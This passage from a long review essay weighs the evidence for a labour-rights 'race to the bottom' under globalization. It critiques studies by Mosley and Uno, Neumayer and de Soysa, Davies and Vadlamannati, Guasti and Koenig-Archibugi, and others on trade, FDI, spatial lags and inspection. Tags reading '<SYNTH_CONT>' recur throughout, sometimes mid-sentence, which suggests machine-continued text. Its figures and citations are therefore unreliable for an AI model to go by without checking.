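In the Labour Rights Indicators, by contrast, the average score for law worsened steadily between 2000 and 2015, from about 3.2 to 3.4, and coded legal violations rose from 1,516 to 1,787. Practice worsened between 2000 and 2005 and then improved slightly. Kucera and Sari think that much of the early deterioration in practice may reflect more thorough union surveys, but they consider the legal trend free of this problem because they code laws retroactively. A race to the bottom confined to enforcement would produce the opposite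 pattern, with practice worsening while the law stayed the same.

A change in a regional average can also come from only a few countries. In the Middle East and North Africa, the legal score improved from 8.0 to 7.5, mainly because Bahrain and Oman no longer received the automatic 10.

In the latest UN figures, the world average for indicator 8.8.2 worsened from 4.54 in 2015 to 4.88 in 2023, then improved to 4.83 in 2024. These averages give more weight to countries with large labour forces, and improvements in Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines drove the recent recovery. If every country counts equally, the deterioration since 2015 is 12.9% instead of 6.4%, with no recovery in the last year. Latin America and the Caribbean deteriorated most (by 0.87 points), followed by Europe and Northern America (0.52), while sub-Saharan Africa improved slightly. Between 2023 and 2024 the score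 did not change in 80% of countries.

The trade union confederation publishes its own index, in which higher ratings are worse. ITUC (2026) reports the worst averages for Europe and the Americas since the index began in 2014. Democracy Without Borders gives these averages as 2.80 and 3.72, and says Africa improved slightly, to 3.91. ITUC campaigns for unions and has an interest in drawing attention to violations, but the UN indicator, which does not use ITUC's reports, shows changes in the same direction for these regions.

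### Why the decline does not convict trade

Any other trend that spread during the decades of globalization would correlate with the decline just as trade does. The ITUC, for example, blames the growing influence of the far right for putting workers at risk in countries such as Argentina and France, which it downgraded in 2026. A government influenced by the far right might restrict strikes even if its exporters faced no foreign competition.

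Trade may even have slowed the decline. Greenhill and colleagues, who argue for a California effect, found that average standards fell slightly in their data and suggest that they would have fallen further without this effect. Choosing between these explanations requires comparing countries.

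## Cross-country studies of trade openness and foreign investment

If competition for orders and factories weakens workers' rights, then among similar countries, those that depend more on trade and foreign investment should treat unions worse. Two pairs of researchers tested this in the mid-2000s with versions of Kucera's checklist and reached opposite conclusions about trade.

Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Collective labour rights were better where more foreign investment flowed in, but worse where trade was larger relative to national income. Mosley's explanation is that multinationals that own factories want to recruit and keep skilled workers, while independent subcontractors compete mainly on labour costs. Domestic institutions and labour rights in neighbouring countries also predicted how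 a country treated its unions.

In *Globalization and the Right to Free Association and Collective Bargaining*, Neumayer and de Soysa (2005) compared 139 countries, 116 of them developing, at a single point in time. They related violations of these rights in the mid-1990s to each country's average trade openness and stock of FDI over 1990–1994. Their controls included income per person, democracy, left-wing government, region, the size of the industrial sector and ratification of the two main ILO conventions on union rights.

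In this study, more open countries had fewer violations. On a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), a 10-percentage-point increase in trade relative to income was associated with a score about 0.18 points lower in the basic model. A one-standard-deviation increase in trade (46 percentage points) was associated with a score 0.78 to 1.28 points lower, depending on the model, and up to 1.63 points lower among developing countries alone. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy was associated with a score about 1.3 points lower in the basic model. The stock of FDI had no statistically significant effect.

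Neumayer and de Soysa suggest that governments of open economies may grant workers stronger rights to compensate them for their exposure to foreign shocks. Some researchers give the same reason for the higher public spending of open economies.

### Why the two studies disagree on trade

Rich countries cannot explain the disagreement, because Neumayer and de Soysa got the same result without them. A more likely reason is that the two studies make different comparisons. Take two invented countries, with higher scores for better rights:

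| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | Trade 40%, rights 26 | Trade 60%, rights 24 |
| **Country B** | Trade 100%, rights 30 | Trade 120%, rights 28 |

The more open country has better rights in each year, but rights get worse in both countries as trade grows. A regression that pools all four observations mixes these two patterns, and the sign of its trade coefficient depends on which is stronger. Adding year effects removes the decline that A and B share, leaving only the comparison between them, in which more trade goes with better rights. Adding country effects as well would leave no variation to estimate from, because trade changed by the same amount in both countries, and so did rights.

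Neumayer and de Soysa compared countries at a single point in time, so a worldwide trend could not affect their result. They criticised a 2005 draft of Mosley and Uno's paper for omitting year effects, even though trade and recorded violations were both changing over time. Mosley and Uno's negative result for trade might therefore reflect two coinciding trends. This is probably not the whole explanation, because foreign investment also grew while rights declined, yet Mosley and Uno found a positive link between investment and rights.

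Neumayer and de Soysa's own result has a different weakness. They had only one observation per country, so they could not include country effects, and any lasting national characteristic missing from their controls, such as population, could distort the estimate. Countries with small populations tend to trade more relative to their income, because they make fewer of the things they need. They also tend to score better on the index, because it ignores how many people an abuse affects. Some of the benefit that Neumayer and de Soysa attribute to trade may therefore be due to small populations.

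Neumayer and de Soysa's instruments do not solve this problem. To check that labour rights were not driving trade, they predicted each country's trade, FDI and income from factors such as its population, land area and distance from major markets. The estimated benefit of trade was often larger with these instruments. But if population affects recorded violations directly, it is not a valid instrument. Nearly all of their models passed a standard test of whether the instruments gave consistent answers, but such a test can miss a flaw that several instruments share, and population and land area both reflect a country's size.

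Mosley and Uno seem to have accounted for population, since Messerschmidt and Janz cite them among the studies that found weaker rights in larger countries. That may be another reason for the opposite signs. Adding population to Neumayer and de Soysa's controls would show how much it matters.

The findings on FDI conflict less than they appear to, because Mosley and Uno found a positive effect on labour rights for annual inflows, while Neumayer and de Soysa found no effect for the accumulated stock. According to Neumayer and de Soysa, the stock also made no difference in the main estimates of Mosley and Uno's 2005 draft. It was associated with worse rights once Mosley and Uno added the share of workers in industry, which greatly reduced their sample.

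### Different investments and different rights

Neumayer and de Soysa suspected that their finding on FDI combined different effects, with investment in factories perhaps helping unions more than investment in mines and oil wells, but they had no data by sector. Blanton and Blanton (2012), in *Labor Rights and Foreign Direct Investment*, later separated investment by industry. According to Messerschmidt and Janz, they found that investment in manufacturing improved labour rights and investment in services weakened them. These effects could cancel out in a country that received both.

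The form of investment may matter too. Messerschmidt and Janz cite a 2019 study by Biglaiser and Lee that found better labour rights with joint ventures and with greenfield investment, in which a foreign firm builds a new operation. Mergers and acquisitions had no significant effect. A takeover does not necessarily add jobs, so a host government may have less to gain or lose from it.

Messerschmidt and Janz used the Cambridge index of labour laws to examine different types of labour rights separately in 75 developing countries from 1982 to 2010. Larger FDI inflows were associated with stronger laws on unions and strikes but weaker laws on employment contracts, working time and dismissal. This matches their expectation that governments would compete by weakening the more expensive protections.

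The effects are tiny, however. Each set of laws has a score between 0 and 1, and even a tenfold increase in inflows relative to national income would lower the score for working conditions by less than 0.01. Introducing full protection on a single item, such as annual leave, would raise it by about 0.04. The results may also be less certain than they appear, because labour laws seldom change, so 29 annual observations of one country contain much less information than observations of 29 different countries. Messerschmidt and Janz clustered their standard errors by year, which does not correct for this.

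Their estimates for trade are much larger, though they received less attention in the paper. Countries with more trade had weaker rules on employment contracts but stronger rules on working time. For both types of rules, a given percentage increase in trade had more than 15 times the effect of the same increase in FDI inflows. If governments simply cut whatever is expensive, we would expect weaker working-time rules too, because shorter hours and overtime pay also cost employers money.

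In *The Globalization of Production, Industrial Upgrading, & Collective Labor Rights*, Roberts examined labour laws and labour practices separately in 55 low- and middle-income countries between 1985 and 2002. When the stock of FDI rose by one standard deviation, labour practices worsened by 0.38 standard deviations. Manufactured exports to rich countries were also associated with worse practices, but the direct effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. FDI had no clear link with labour laws, so its effect resembles a race to the bottom in enforcement.

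Roberts proposed that exporting to rich countries creates mostly unskilled factory jobs, and that unskilled workers are easier to replace and so less able to demand their rights. The data support this only weakly, since the change in skills accounted for less than a tenth of the total effect of exports on labour practices.

Roberts's larger result, for FDI, may come from coinciding trends. The equations include country effects but no year effects. In the same sample, the average stock of FDI rose by 83% while labour practices steadily declined, so a regression would tend to link the two even if the decline had another cause. Even if FDI did worsen practices, governments may not have been responsible, because the index also counts violations by employers. Jirjahn, reviewing research on foreign multinationals, finds signs that they can make it harder for workers in host countries to organise.

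None of these four studies includes both country and year effects in its main model:

| Study | More trade | More FDI | Country effects | Year effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley and Uno | Worse rights | Better rights (inflows) | No | Not in the 2005 draft |
| Neumayer and de Soysa | Better rights | No clear effect (stock) | Impossible with one period | Unnecessary with one period |
| Messerschmidt and Janz | Mixed | Stronger union laws, weaker laws on working conditions (inflows) | Only in a further check | Yes |
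| Roberts | Worse practices (manufactured exports to rich countries) | Worse practices (stock) | Yes | No |

Messerschmidt and Janz write that their results stayed largely the same when they added country effects.

### When a third factor moves both

Including both sets of effects would still not control for the case Im and McLaren describe, in which a pro-business party attracts investors with a tax cut and restricts unions for unrelated reasons. The restrictions would be in force even if no investor had responded to the tax cut.

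The opposite mistake is just as possible. A dictatorship might fall, and the new government might legalise unions and welcome foreign firms. Investment and labour rights would rise together, and a researcher could mistake the effects of democracy for a climb to the top. Controlling for democracy helps, but a yearly democracy score may not capture every change a new government makes.

Labour rights may also affect investment. *Foreign Direct Investment and Labor Rights*, a study of 82 developing countries, found that multinationals invested more where governments respected these rights. Some of the positive link that Mosley and Uno found could therefore reflect the effect of rights on investment.

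The party in the pro-business example might instead restrict unions because it hopes to attract investors. Competition for FDI would then have weakened labour rights, as critics claim, but the investment itself would not be the cause, since it would arrive later or not at all. A study that perfectly isolated the effect of actual investment could still miss a race to the bottom driven by governments' hopes of attracting it.

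### Im and McLaren's test

Im and McLaren tried to isolate the effect of actual investment. They used Mosley's index of collective rights for 1985 to 2002, on which higher scores, up to a maximum of 37, mean better protection. In their data, most countries received more FDI and had weaker labour rights in 2000 than in 1990. But among these countries, those with the largest increases in FDI did not have the largest declines in rights.

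They began by regressing labour rights on the stock of FDI relative to national income, with country and year effects. They also allowed rights to follow a different path over time in richer countries and in former communist ones. They measured each country's income at the start of the period, because later income could depend on foreign investment.

The estimated effect was almost zero. An increase in FDI equal to 23% of national income, the gap between a country with fairly low FDI and one with fairly high FDI, was associated with a fall of about 0.02 points in labour rights. The estimate is precise, but a few extreme cases may have influenced it heavily. The average FDI stock was 38% of national income, but the highest was nearly 2,400%, a level more typical of a financial centre than of a country with many foreign factories.

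The year effects also limit the test, because they would absorb any decline in labour rights that global competition caused equally in every country. The test can detect a race to the bottom only if countries with larger increases in FDI weakened rights more than others did.

Im and McLaren then built an instrument to deal with cases like the pro-business party. It predicts a country's FDI from how much its usual source countries invest elsewhere. For example, Japan might have supplied 80% of one host country's foreign investment in 1985 and France 20%, with the shares reversed in a second host. If Japan's investment in the rest of the world then triples and France's stays the same, predicted investment grows by 160% in the first host (0.8 × 200%) but only by 40% in the second. Since neither host's government caused the rise in Japanese investment, any difference in how their labour rights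 then change is less likely to come from domestic politics.

In Im and McLaren's basic version, this instrument hardly predicted FDI. The first-stage F statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, was 0.16, and researchers usually want at least 10. The resulting estimate is so imprecise that the same increase in FDI could have lowered labour rights by 46 points or raised them by 31, on an index with a maximum of 37. The estimate therefore provides no evidence for or against a race to the bottom.

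Even a stronger instrument of this kind might be invalid, because Japan's investment in other countries includes its investment in the host country's rivals. If a government weakens unions because it sees factories going to a neighbour, the instrument affects labour rights through competition as well as through the host's own FDI.

Next, Im and McLaren tested whether the effect depends on how far away a country's competitors are. They expected FDI to harm labour rights more where competitors are close, on the reasoning that firms can more easily move factories between neighbouring countries. They found the opposite. More FDI raised labour rights in countries with nearby competitors and lowered them in countries with distant ones. The instrument was strong in this version, with an F statistic of about 20. For the median country, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

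Im and McLaren describe all these effects as relatively small. That seems fair for countries with distant competitors, where the same increase in FDI lowered rights by roughly 1 to 2.5 points. But for countries with the nearest competitors, it raised rights by more than 6 points, about half the gap between a country with fairly weak rights and one with fairly strong rights. When Im and McLaren measured distance by differences in industrial structure instead of geography, the instrument was again too weak to be useful.

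Im and McLaren's last test counted competitors directly. For each country that invests in a host, they counted the other places where it invests, then combined the counts with an adjustment for overlap. The average host had about 104 competitors. This test comes closer to examining their theoretical prediction that adding host countries weakens bargaining rights. Fifty more competitors were associated with a fall of only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But they had no instrument for this count, and their investment data covered only investors from OECD countries, who held about 60% of the world's FDI in 2000.

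These figures come from their 2021 draft. In the 2023 version, Im and McLaren still concluded that there is little evidence that globalization moves labour rights in either direction, and the *Journal of Development Economics* published the paper in 2026. The conclusion is reasonable if it means that nobody has found a consistent effect in these data, but the main instrument was too weak to show that there is no effect.

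The data also end in 2002, the year after China joined the WTO, so they exclude most of the period in which other exporters had to compete with China as a member. They also exclude the more recent decline in labour rights, which Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso note happened while world trade kept growing.

### What a trade-to-income ratio leaves out

A country's trade openness, usually measured as the ratio of its exports plus imports to GDP, shows how much it trades, which can be very different from how much competition it faces. An oil exporter might have a ratio of 100%, but its buyers will not switch to a neighbouring country just because that country has banned strikes. A clothing exporter with a ratio of 30% might compete with dozens of countries that sell nearly identical shirts, and lose orders over a few cents. The race-to-the-bottom hypothesis predicts more pressure on workers in the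 clothing exporter, but a regression on trade openness treats the oil exporter as more exposed.

The ratio also counts the full value of goods that cross the border more than once. If a factory imports $80 of cloth and exports $100 of shirts, it adds $180 to trade but only $20 to national income. The ratio therefore rises when a country starts assembling imported parts, even if few local workers depend on the new exports.

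Competition can even make the ratio fall. When a cheaper rival takes a country's orders, its exports shrink, and it looks less open just as its government comes under more pressure to cut costs. Labour rights could then worsen as openness falls. If the government instead keeps the orders by ignoring violations of labour law, rights would worsen but the ratio may not change. Either case would make trade look less harmful than it was.

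Researchers have tried to find better measures of competitive pressure. Greenhill and colleagues look at whom a country trades with instead of how much it trades, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi measure how directly countries compete for export markets.

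## Studies of whether governments follow their competitors

The most direct test of a race to the bottom is whether a country's labour standards fall when its competitors' standards do. Researchers run this test with a spatial lag, which is an average of other countries' standards, weighted by how strongly each one competes with that country.

Suppose that three countries compete for investors who prefer large economies. Each government then pays attention to the other two in proportion to their national income (GDP):

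| Country | GDP | Standards score | Spatial lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | 30 | 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 20 = 23 |
| B | $300 billion | 24 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 |
| C | $100 billion | 20 | 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 24 = 25.5 |

In a simple example, country A has two competitors, B and C, and B has three quarters of their combined GDP. A's spatial lag is the average of their scores, weighted by GDP, so a 4-point drop in B's score lowers it by 3 points and the same drop in C's score lowers it by 1. The regression estimates how much a country's own score changes for each point of change in its lag, which is the slope of the reaction function. A positive slope alone does not prove a race to the bottom, because scores could be rising together as well as falling together.

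Much depends on the weights, because a researcher who picks the wrong competitors may miss a race or find one that does not exist.

### Following the largest economies

Davies and Vadlamannati believed they were the first to estimate a spatial lag for labour standards. They used Mosley and Uno's scores for collective labour rights and weighted countries by GDP, reasoning that large markets attract investors, so a government would be more threatened by a cut in standards in a large economy than in a small one. When the weighted average elsewhere fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points in the same year. A fall of 2.4 points elsewhere (one standard deviation) would lower the country's score by about one point, or 3.8% of the average score.

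These figures come from Davies and Vadlamannati's 2011 working paper on 148 developing countries. Their published article, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years, including developed ones. They again found that countries' standards move together, more so in practice than in law, and most strongly among developing countries with weak standards. The pattern therefore held in a different sample, although the exact coefficients may differ.

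In the working paper, Davies and Vadlamannati also tried weighting countries by income per person and by trade openness:

| Countries weighted by | All collective rights | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Income per person | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Trade openness | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The contrast between laws and practices is clear only with GDP weights. With openness weights, the coefficient is larger for laws than for practices. But average laws changed less than average practices, so a typical fall in other countries still had a slightly smaller effect on a country's laws (2.2%) than on its practices (2.6%). The gap was wider with income weights, at 2.3% for laws and 5.6% for practices.

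Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments "put on a good face" by passing labour laws and then let firms ignore them. They also found that countries that had ratified the two main ILO conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. Some of the difference in practices may be due to reporting, however, because the ILO has more reason to examine countries that have ratified the conventions, and so to record violations there.

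They then divided the countries at the median score. The coefficient was 0.45 among countries with weaker rights, but 0.06 and not statistically significant among those with stronger rights. The stronger group did respond a little to the weaker one (0.22). Following was stronger in the richer half of the sample than in the poorer half, so weak rights were not simply a proxy for poverty. Countries mostly followed others in their own half, perhaps because different groups compete for different kinds of investment.

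The results for these subgroups are less reliable than those for the full sample. A standard check on the instruments gave a p-value of 1.000 in every subgroup, which usually means there are too many instruments for the check to detect a problem. Davies and Vadlamannati acknowledge this, but say they got comparable results with far fewer instruments.

The regional results fit the idea of a global race less well. Countries followed each other in Latin America and, for practices only, in the Middle East and North Africa. There was no clear link in sub-Saharan Africa or Europe. In Asia the coefficient was negative, meaning that a country's labour rights tended to improve when its neighbours' got worse. This result disappeared when Davies and Vadlamannati left out China and India, but they still found no sign that Asian countries followed each other. Critics of globalization might most expect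 a race in Asia, where many countries compete to make clothes and electronics for the same buyers.

### Why year effects reverse the result

Davies and Vadlamannati, like Olney in his work on employment protection, controlled for time with a straight-line trend. When they replaced the trend with year effects, the coefficient for all collective rights changed from 0.41 to −5.8, and the coefficients for practices and laws became −8.2 and −4.9. Taken literally, −5.8 means a country would raise its score by almost 6 points if all the others lowered theirs by one, which is hard to believe.

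The three invented countries show how such numbers arise even though no country has responded to another. A has the highest score and the lowest spatial lag, while C has the lowest score and the highest lag. This happens because each country's lag averages only the other countries' scores, so a high scorer's lag leaves out its own high score. With year effects, the regression has to rely on differences between countries in the same year, where high scores go with low lags.

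If the three economies were the same size, the coefficient would be exactly −2, whatever their governments did. With 148 equal-sized economies, it would be −147. Country effects do not solve the problem, because when a country's score rises relative to the others, its lag falls relative to theirs.

Davies and Vadlamannati give this as one of two reasons to avoid year effects. The other is that competition may push similar countries towards similar standards, and year effects would then remove the changes in standards that competition had caused.

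They are right that the negative estimates are not evidence against a race, but that does not make the estimate of 0.41 reliable. With GDP weights, the spatial lags for Latvia and Laos are both made up mainly of the same few large economies, so they are nearly identical in any given year. The estimate therefore comes mostly from comparing only 18 years. If anything else lowered scores around the world, such as a global recession or more thorough reporting by unions, it would look as though governments were following each other. A straight-line trend removes such influences only if they grow at a steady rate.

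The results show signs of this. Before Davies and Vadlamannati added the spatial lag, their model showed an unexplained decline in rights of about 0.29 points a year. Once they added it, this trend turned slightly positive, so governments following each other accounted for slightly more than the whole worldwide decline in the model.

The model also implies that the decline should have accelerated. It includes each country's own score from the previous year, with a coefficient of 0.75. If every country's score fell by one point, the model would predict a fall of 0.75 / (1 − 0.41), or about 1.27 points, the next year, then 1.6, and so on without limit. The estimate of 0.41 is probably too high, though the margin of error allows for a weaker response that dies out, and the estimates for practices alone imply one.

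Davies and Vadlamannati reply that a trend alone would affect all their results alike. For example, laws and practices both declined, yet when they weighted other countries by GDP, they found that governments followed them only in practices. This argument is reasonable, but the difference has other possible explanations. The weighted average for laws varied only about half as much as the average for practices, so any following in laws would be harder to detect. Changes in reporting also affect scores for practices more than scores for laws.

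### Following countries that sell the same products

GDP weights don't reflect what a country produces. Bangladesh probably cares more about Cambodia, which also exports clothes, than about Saudi Arabia, whose economy is far larger. Theory also supports weighting by similarity, since Im and McLaren expect new competitors that closely resemble a country to worsen its labour standards.

In *Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights* (2018), the political scientist Zhiyuan Wang tested whether countries' labour standards depend on those of their competitors. He gave more weight to countries with similar exports, and also considered competition for foreign investment and from imports. Using scores for 1994 to 2009, he found that labour practices depended on those of a country's competitors and were getting worse around the world. Labour laws, however, were largely independent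 of competitors' laws. Wang's explanation is that repealing a protection does a government more political and reputational harm than failing to enforce it. He got very similar results with Mosley and Uno's data.

Wang left out country effects because including them would have biased his estimates. That makes his findings hard to interpret, since countries that sell the same things often have other things in common. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, export oil and have long restricted unions. Without country effects, the similarity in their labour practices could appear in a regression as an effect of competition, even if none of them had ever changed its practices in response to another.

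In a companion article, *Institutionalized autocracies, policy interdependence, and labor rights*, Wang examined which autocracies resist downward pressure from abroad. He found that those with political parties and a legislature did, and he attributes this to workers having a regular channel for bargaining with the state. These institutions protected labour laws but made no difference to labour practices, perhaps because a party that represents workers can block a repeal without controlling the police or the labour inspectors.

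Governments may also respond to competitive pressure without cutting standards. *Why Countries Use Trade Deals To Avoid Weakening Labor Laws*, a summary of a 2020 article by Wang, describes governments that sign trade agreements instead. An agreement can bring economic gains without the political damage of weakening legal protections. If this is common, competition could be intense even though labour laws hardly change.

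### Five choices that can decide the answer

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think it is premature to treat these earlier findings as evidence of a race. They argue that the answer depends on how researchers handle five problems, and they designed their test of export competition to address them.

An ordinary spatial lag mixes declines with improvements, so Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi kept only the cases in which competitors' practices had worsened overall since the previous year. This brings the test closer to the theory, but it leaves only 884 observations in one dataset and 765 in the other, out of more than 2,000 possible in each.

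Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also compared products in more detail than Wang had. Wang used the ten broadest categories of the United Nations trade classification, one of which includes both wood products and iron and steel, although a country that exports plywood does not compete much with one that exports girders. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used the next level of the classification, which separates these products, and measured how closely each pair of countries' exports match. They avoided finer categories in their main test because many developing countries have gaps in their detailed trade data.

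Besides similarity, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi considered export volume. They gave more weight to countries that export large volumes of the products in question, because a tiny exporter of shirts has little effect on the price of shirts. Influence therefore no longer has to be equal in both directions, and China's labour practices can matter much more to Cambodia than Cambodia's do to China.

The usual way of calculating a spatial lag also assumes that every country faces the same total amount of competition, because each country's weights add up to 1. North Korea, which trades little, would count as equally exposed as South Korea. If a country had only one competitor, that competitor would get a weight of 1, however little their exports overlapped. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divided all the weights by a single number, which lets the total differ between countries.

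A drawback of this solution is that the spatial lag can rise when a rival with weak protections becomes more of a threat, just as it would if competitors had begun to treat workers better. Suppose that a rival with a low score of 10 increases its exports, so that its weight for a neighbouring country rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Its contribution to the neighbour's spatial lag rises from 2 to 3. If the weights had to add up to 1, a larger weight on a low scorer would instead pull the average down. It is therefore useful that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi ran the test with both kinds of weights.

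Finally, competitors influence each other, so it is hard to tell who is following whom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi related each country's practices to those of its competitors a year earlier. Like Davies and Vadlamannati, they also used competitors' characteristics as instruments, in this case their level of democracy and their government's ideology. The instruments predicted competitors' practices well, unlike those in Im and McLaren's basic test of foreign investment. The results could still be wrong if a wave of democratic protest spread across borders and strengthened unions directly.

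### No sign of a race or a chill

The main results are close to zero in both datasets:

| | Mosley's scores | WorkR scores |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1985–2002 | 1994–2010 |
| Countries | 137 | 144 |
| Observations | 884 | 765 |
| Effect of competitors' practices | 0.004 | −0.025 |
| Standard error | 0.025 | 0.060 |

A race to the bottom would produce a clearly positive estimate. The range of plausible values extends about two standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) on either side of the estimate. That range is roughly −0.05 to 0.05 for the earlier period and −0.14 to 0.09 for the later one.

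Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also found no race when they included improvements, ignored export volumes, used finer product categories, or looked only at low- and middle-income countries or only at non-democracies, where workers have the least power to resist. When they made the weights on each country's competitors add up to 1, the coefficient became significantly negative in the earlier data and remained insignificant in the later data. Their unusual way of weighting competitors therefore does not explain why they found no race.

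They let the average level of rights shift every five years, which is more careful than assuming a straight-line trend. They left full year effects out of the main test because of the bias towards negative results. In a version that included them, competitors' practices still had no significant effect.

Only one of the variants Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi describe gave a positive result, and it was only weakly significant. It used the WorkR scores and Wang's ten broad product categories, and left out each country's score from the previous year. This suggests that broad categories may explain part of Wang's finding. Missing country effects are a less likely explanation on their own, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also found nothing in simpler models without them.

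Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also ran their indirect test for regulatory chill and found no evidence that countries improve their labour practices after their competitors do.

This counts against a chill that lifts as soon as rivals improve, but other kinds are possible. A government might wait several years to be sure that a rival's reforms will last. It might also worry more about its least protective competitor than about the average one. If one rival improved while another continued to jail organisers, the weighted score would rise, but the government might feel no safer. The WorkR scores are also too coarse to capture some improvements.

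### How far the studies disagree

Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for export markets, so both results could be right. A government might promise a car manufacturer a plant without unions, yet do nothing to help its existing clothing exporters when a rival country weakens workers' rights. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say that their result does not necessarily apply to investment, which they included only as a control.

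But little in the positive finding ties it to investment in particular. Davies and Vadlamannati assumed that governments watch economies that are large, rich or open, and did not use data on which countries compete for the same investors. The same estimates could arise if governments copied influential countries for political reasons, or if rights declined in many places at once for reasons unrelated to investors.

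The coefficients are also on different scales, so dividing 0.41 by 0.004 doesn't show how much the responses differ. In Davies and Vadlamannati's study, each country's weights add up to 1, so a one-point fall in every other country lowers the spatial lag by one point. In Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's study, the total varies. If a country's weights added up to 0.1, a one-point fall among all its competitors would lower the lag by only 0.1, and the coefficient would have to be 4.1 to produce the same response as 0.41 in Davies and Vadlamannati's study. If they added up to 10, a coefficient of 0.041 would be enough, which is within the margin of error for the earlier period. A fair comparison would express both results as the effect of a typical fall among competitors.

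Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test could also miss a race to the bottom, because both sets of scores cover only union rights and might not reflect a gradual decline in enforcement.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi point out another problem, which is that governments may act on what they expect their competitors to do. If a country weakens enforcement in 1998 because it expects a rival to do so in 1999, a test that looks for responses a year after the rival's change will miss this response. They partly address this with their instruments and by trying different time lags.

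An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that some countries respond to a cheaper rival by moving into better products, which may involve treating workers better, while others cut standards. If the two groups were about the same size, the estimate would be near zero even though competition was harming workers in about half of the countries.

Some evidence suggests that countries do not always move in the same direction. Guasti's doctoral thesis, *The systemic effects of labour rights promotion* (2020), examined trade agreements with labour provisions. When a country signed one with the United States, its labour conditions improved, but its competitors could respond with more labour abuses. This resembles the pattern in Skak's model, which a test of whether governments follow their competitors would not detect as harm from competition.

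These studies give little support to the idea that countries weaken union rights because rival exporters have done so. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test is the better one because it identifies competitors by what they sell and does not depend on a worldwide trend. The question is still open for investment, since none of these studies combines data on which countries compete for the same investors with a test that counts only declines. The scores used in these studies end by 2010, but CIRIGHTS now extends to 2021, so researchers could repeat the export test on a more recent period.

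Competition may be easier to detect within a country, where firms can move without crossing a border. Yanan Li, Ravi Kanbur and Carl Lin, in *Minimum Wage Competition between Local Governments in China* (2018), found that Chinese cities follow each other both in the minimum wages they set and in how often employers pay less than the minimum. Cities' minimum wages might also move together because provincial governments have a say in all of them. The link between violation rates is harder to explain this way. Violation rates also measure how many workers are underpaid, so they capture changes in enforcement that an index of reported abuses would miss.

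## Labour inspection and the effect of trade conditions

A government can compete for business without changing its labour laws if it stops enforcing them. Wang's results are consistent with this, since countries' labour practices followed those of their competitors but their labour laws did not. However, his scores are based on reported abuses, which are only indirect evidence of what governments do. Counts of inspectors, inspections and fines measure a government's enforcement effort more directly.

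### What weak enforcement is worth to an employer

An employer tempted to break a labour law can compare the money saved with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Ronconi and Raphael (2024), in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World*, borrow this reasoning from the economics of crime. They also report averages from a dataset of 197 countries and territories:

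| Countries | Inspectors per 100,000 workers | Inspections a year per 100,000 workers | Typical fine for breaking the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 1.25 | 10 | $128 |
| Lower-middle-income | 5.4 | 372 | $264 |
| Upper-middle-income | 9.8 | 624 | $1,360 |
| High-income | 12.2 | 1,378 | $2,194 |

Suppose that the average firm has ten workers, no firm gets more than one visit a year, and inspectors fine every offender they visit. In a low-income country, about one firm in a thousand gets a visit each year, and the expected fine for underpaying workers is 13 cents a year. In an upper-middle-income country it is about $85, and in a high-income country about $300. The government of the upper-middle-income country could cut the expected fine to about $42 by halving inspections, without a vote in parliament.

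Payton and Woo (2014), in *Attracting Investment*, model labour protection as a tool for winning foreign investment. The government sets the level of protection, and investors weigh the cost of compliance before deciding whether to invest. A strict code that nobody enforces can therefore be more attractive to investors than a lenient one that officials do enforce. The model shows that this strategy makes sense for a government, but it does not establish whether governments actually use it.

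Kanbur and Ronconi find that countries with stricter labour laws enforce them less, but this pattern probably has older causes than competition for foreign factories. In *Enforcement and the Effective Regulation of Labor*, Ronconi finds that countries with a civil law tradition tend to have stricter codes and weaker enforcement. He suggests that extractive colonial rule left behind monopolies and exploited workers, which later led to strict labour codes. A better test of whether competition weakens enforcement is whether enforcement changes when competition does.

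### Fewer inspections as trade grows

Ronconi (2012), in *Globalization, Domestic Institutions, and Enforcement of Labor Law*, related the number of labour inspections in 18 Latin American countries during the 1990s and 2000s to trade openness. Governments inspected less as their economies became more open, which he considers consistent with a race to the bottom. Left-leaning and more democratic governments inspected more.

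This is some of the most direct evidence for an enforcement race, because it measures something that governments control. However, Ronconi found a shift in the reaction function and did not estimate its slope, so the evidence does not show that governments were following each other. Wider market reforms could also explain the result. Many Latin American governments opened their economies in the 1990s as part of such reforms, and a finance ministry that wanted a smaller state might have cut tariffs and inspectors' budgets in the same few years. Ronconi and Raphael describe findings of this type as "correlates" of enforcement because causes are hard to establish.

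The inspection counts are also not broken down by law, so they cannot show whether governments neglected costly rules, such as overtime pay, before cheaper ones.

Inspections seem to benefit workers in most of the places researchers have examined. Argentina's provinces run most of their own labour inspection, and Ronconi and Raphael describe a study that compared them between 1995 and 2002. Provinces inspected less over the period, and employers complied less with several labour rules. The study used election years as an instrument for inspections, assuming that elections affect compliance only through inspections. Similar work in Brazil also found that inspections raised compliance, but studies in South Africa and Peru found no effect.

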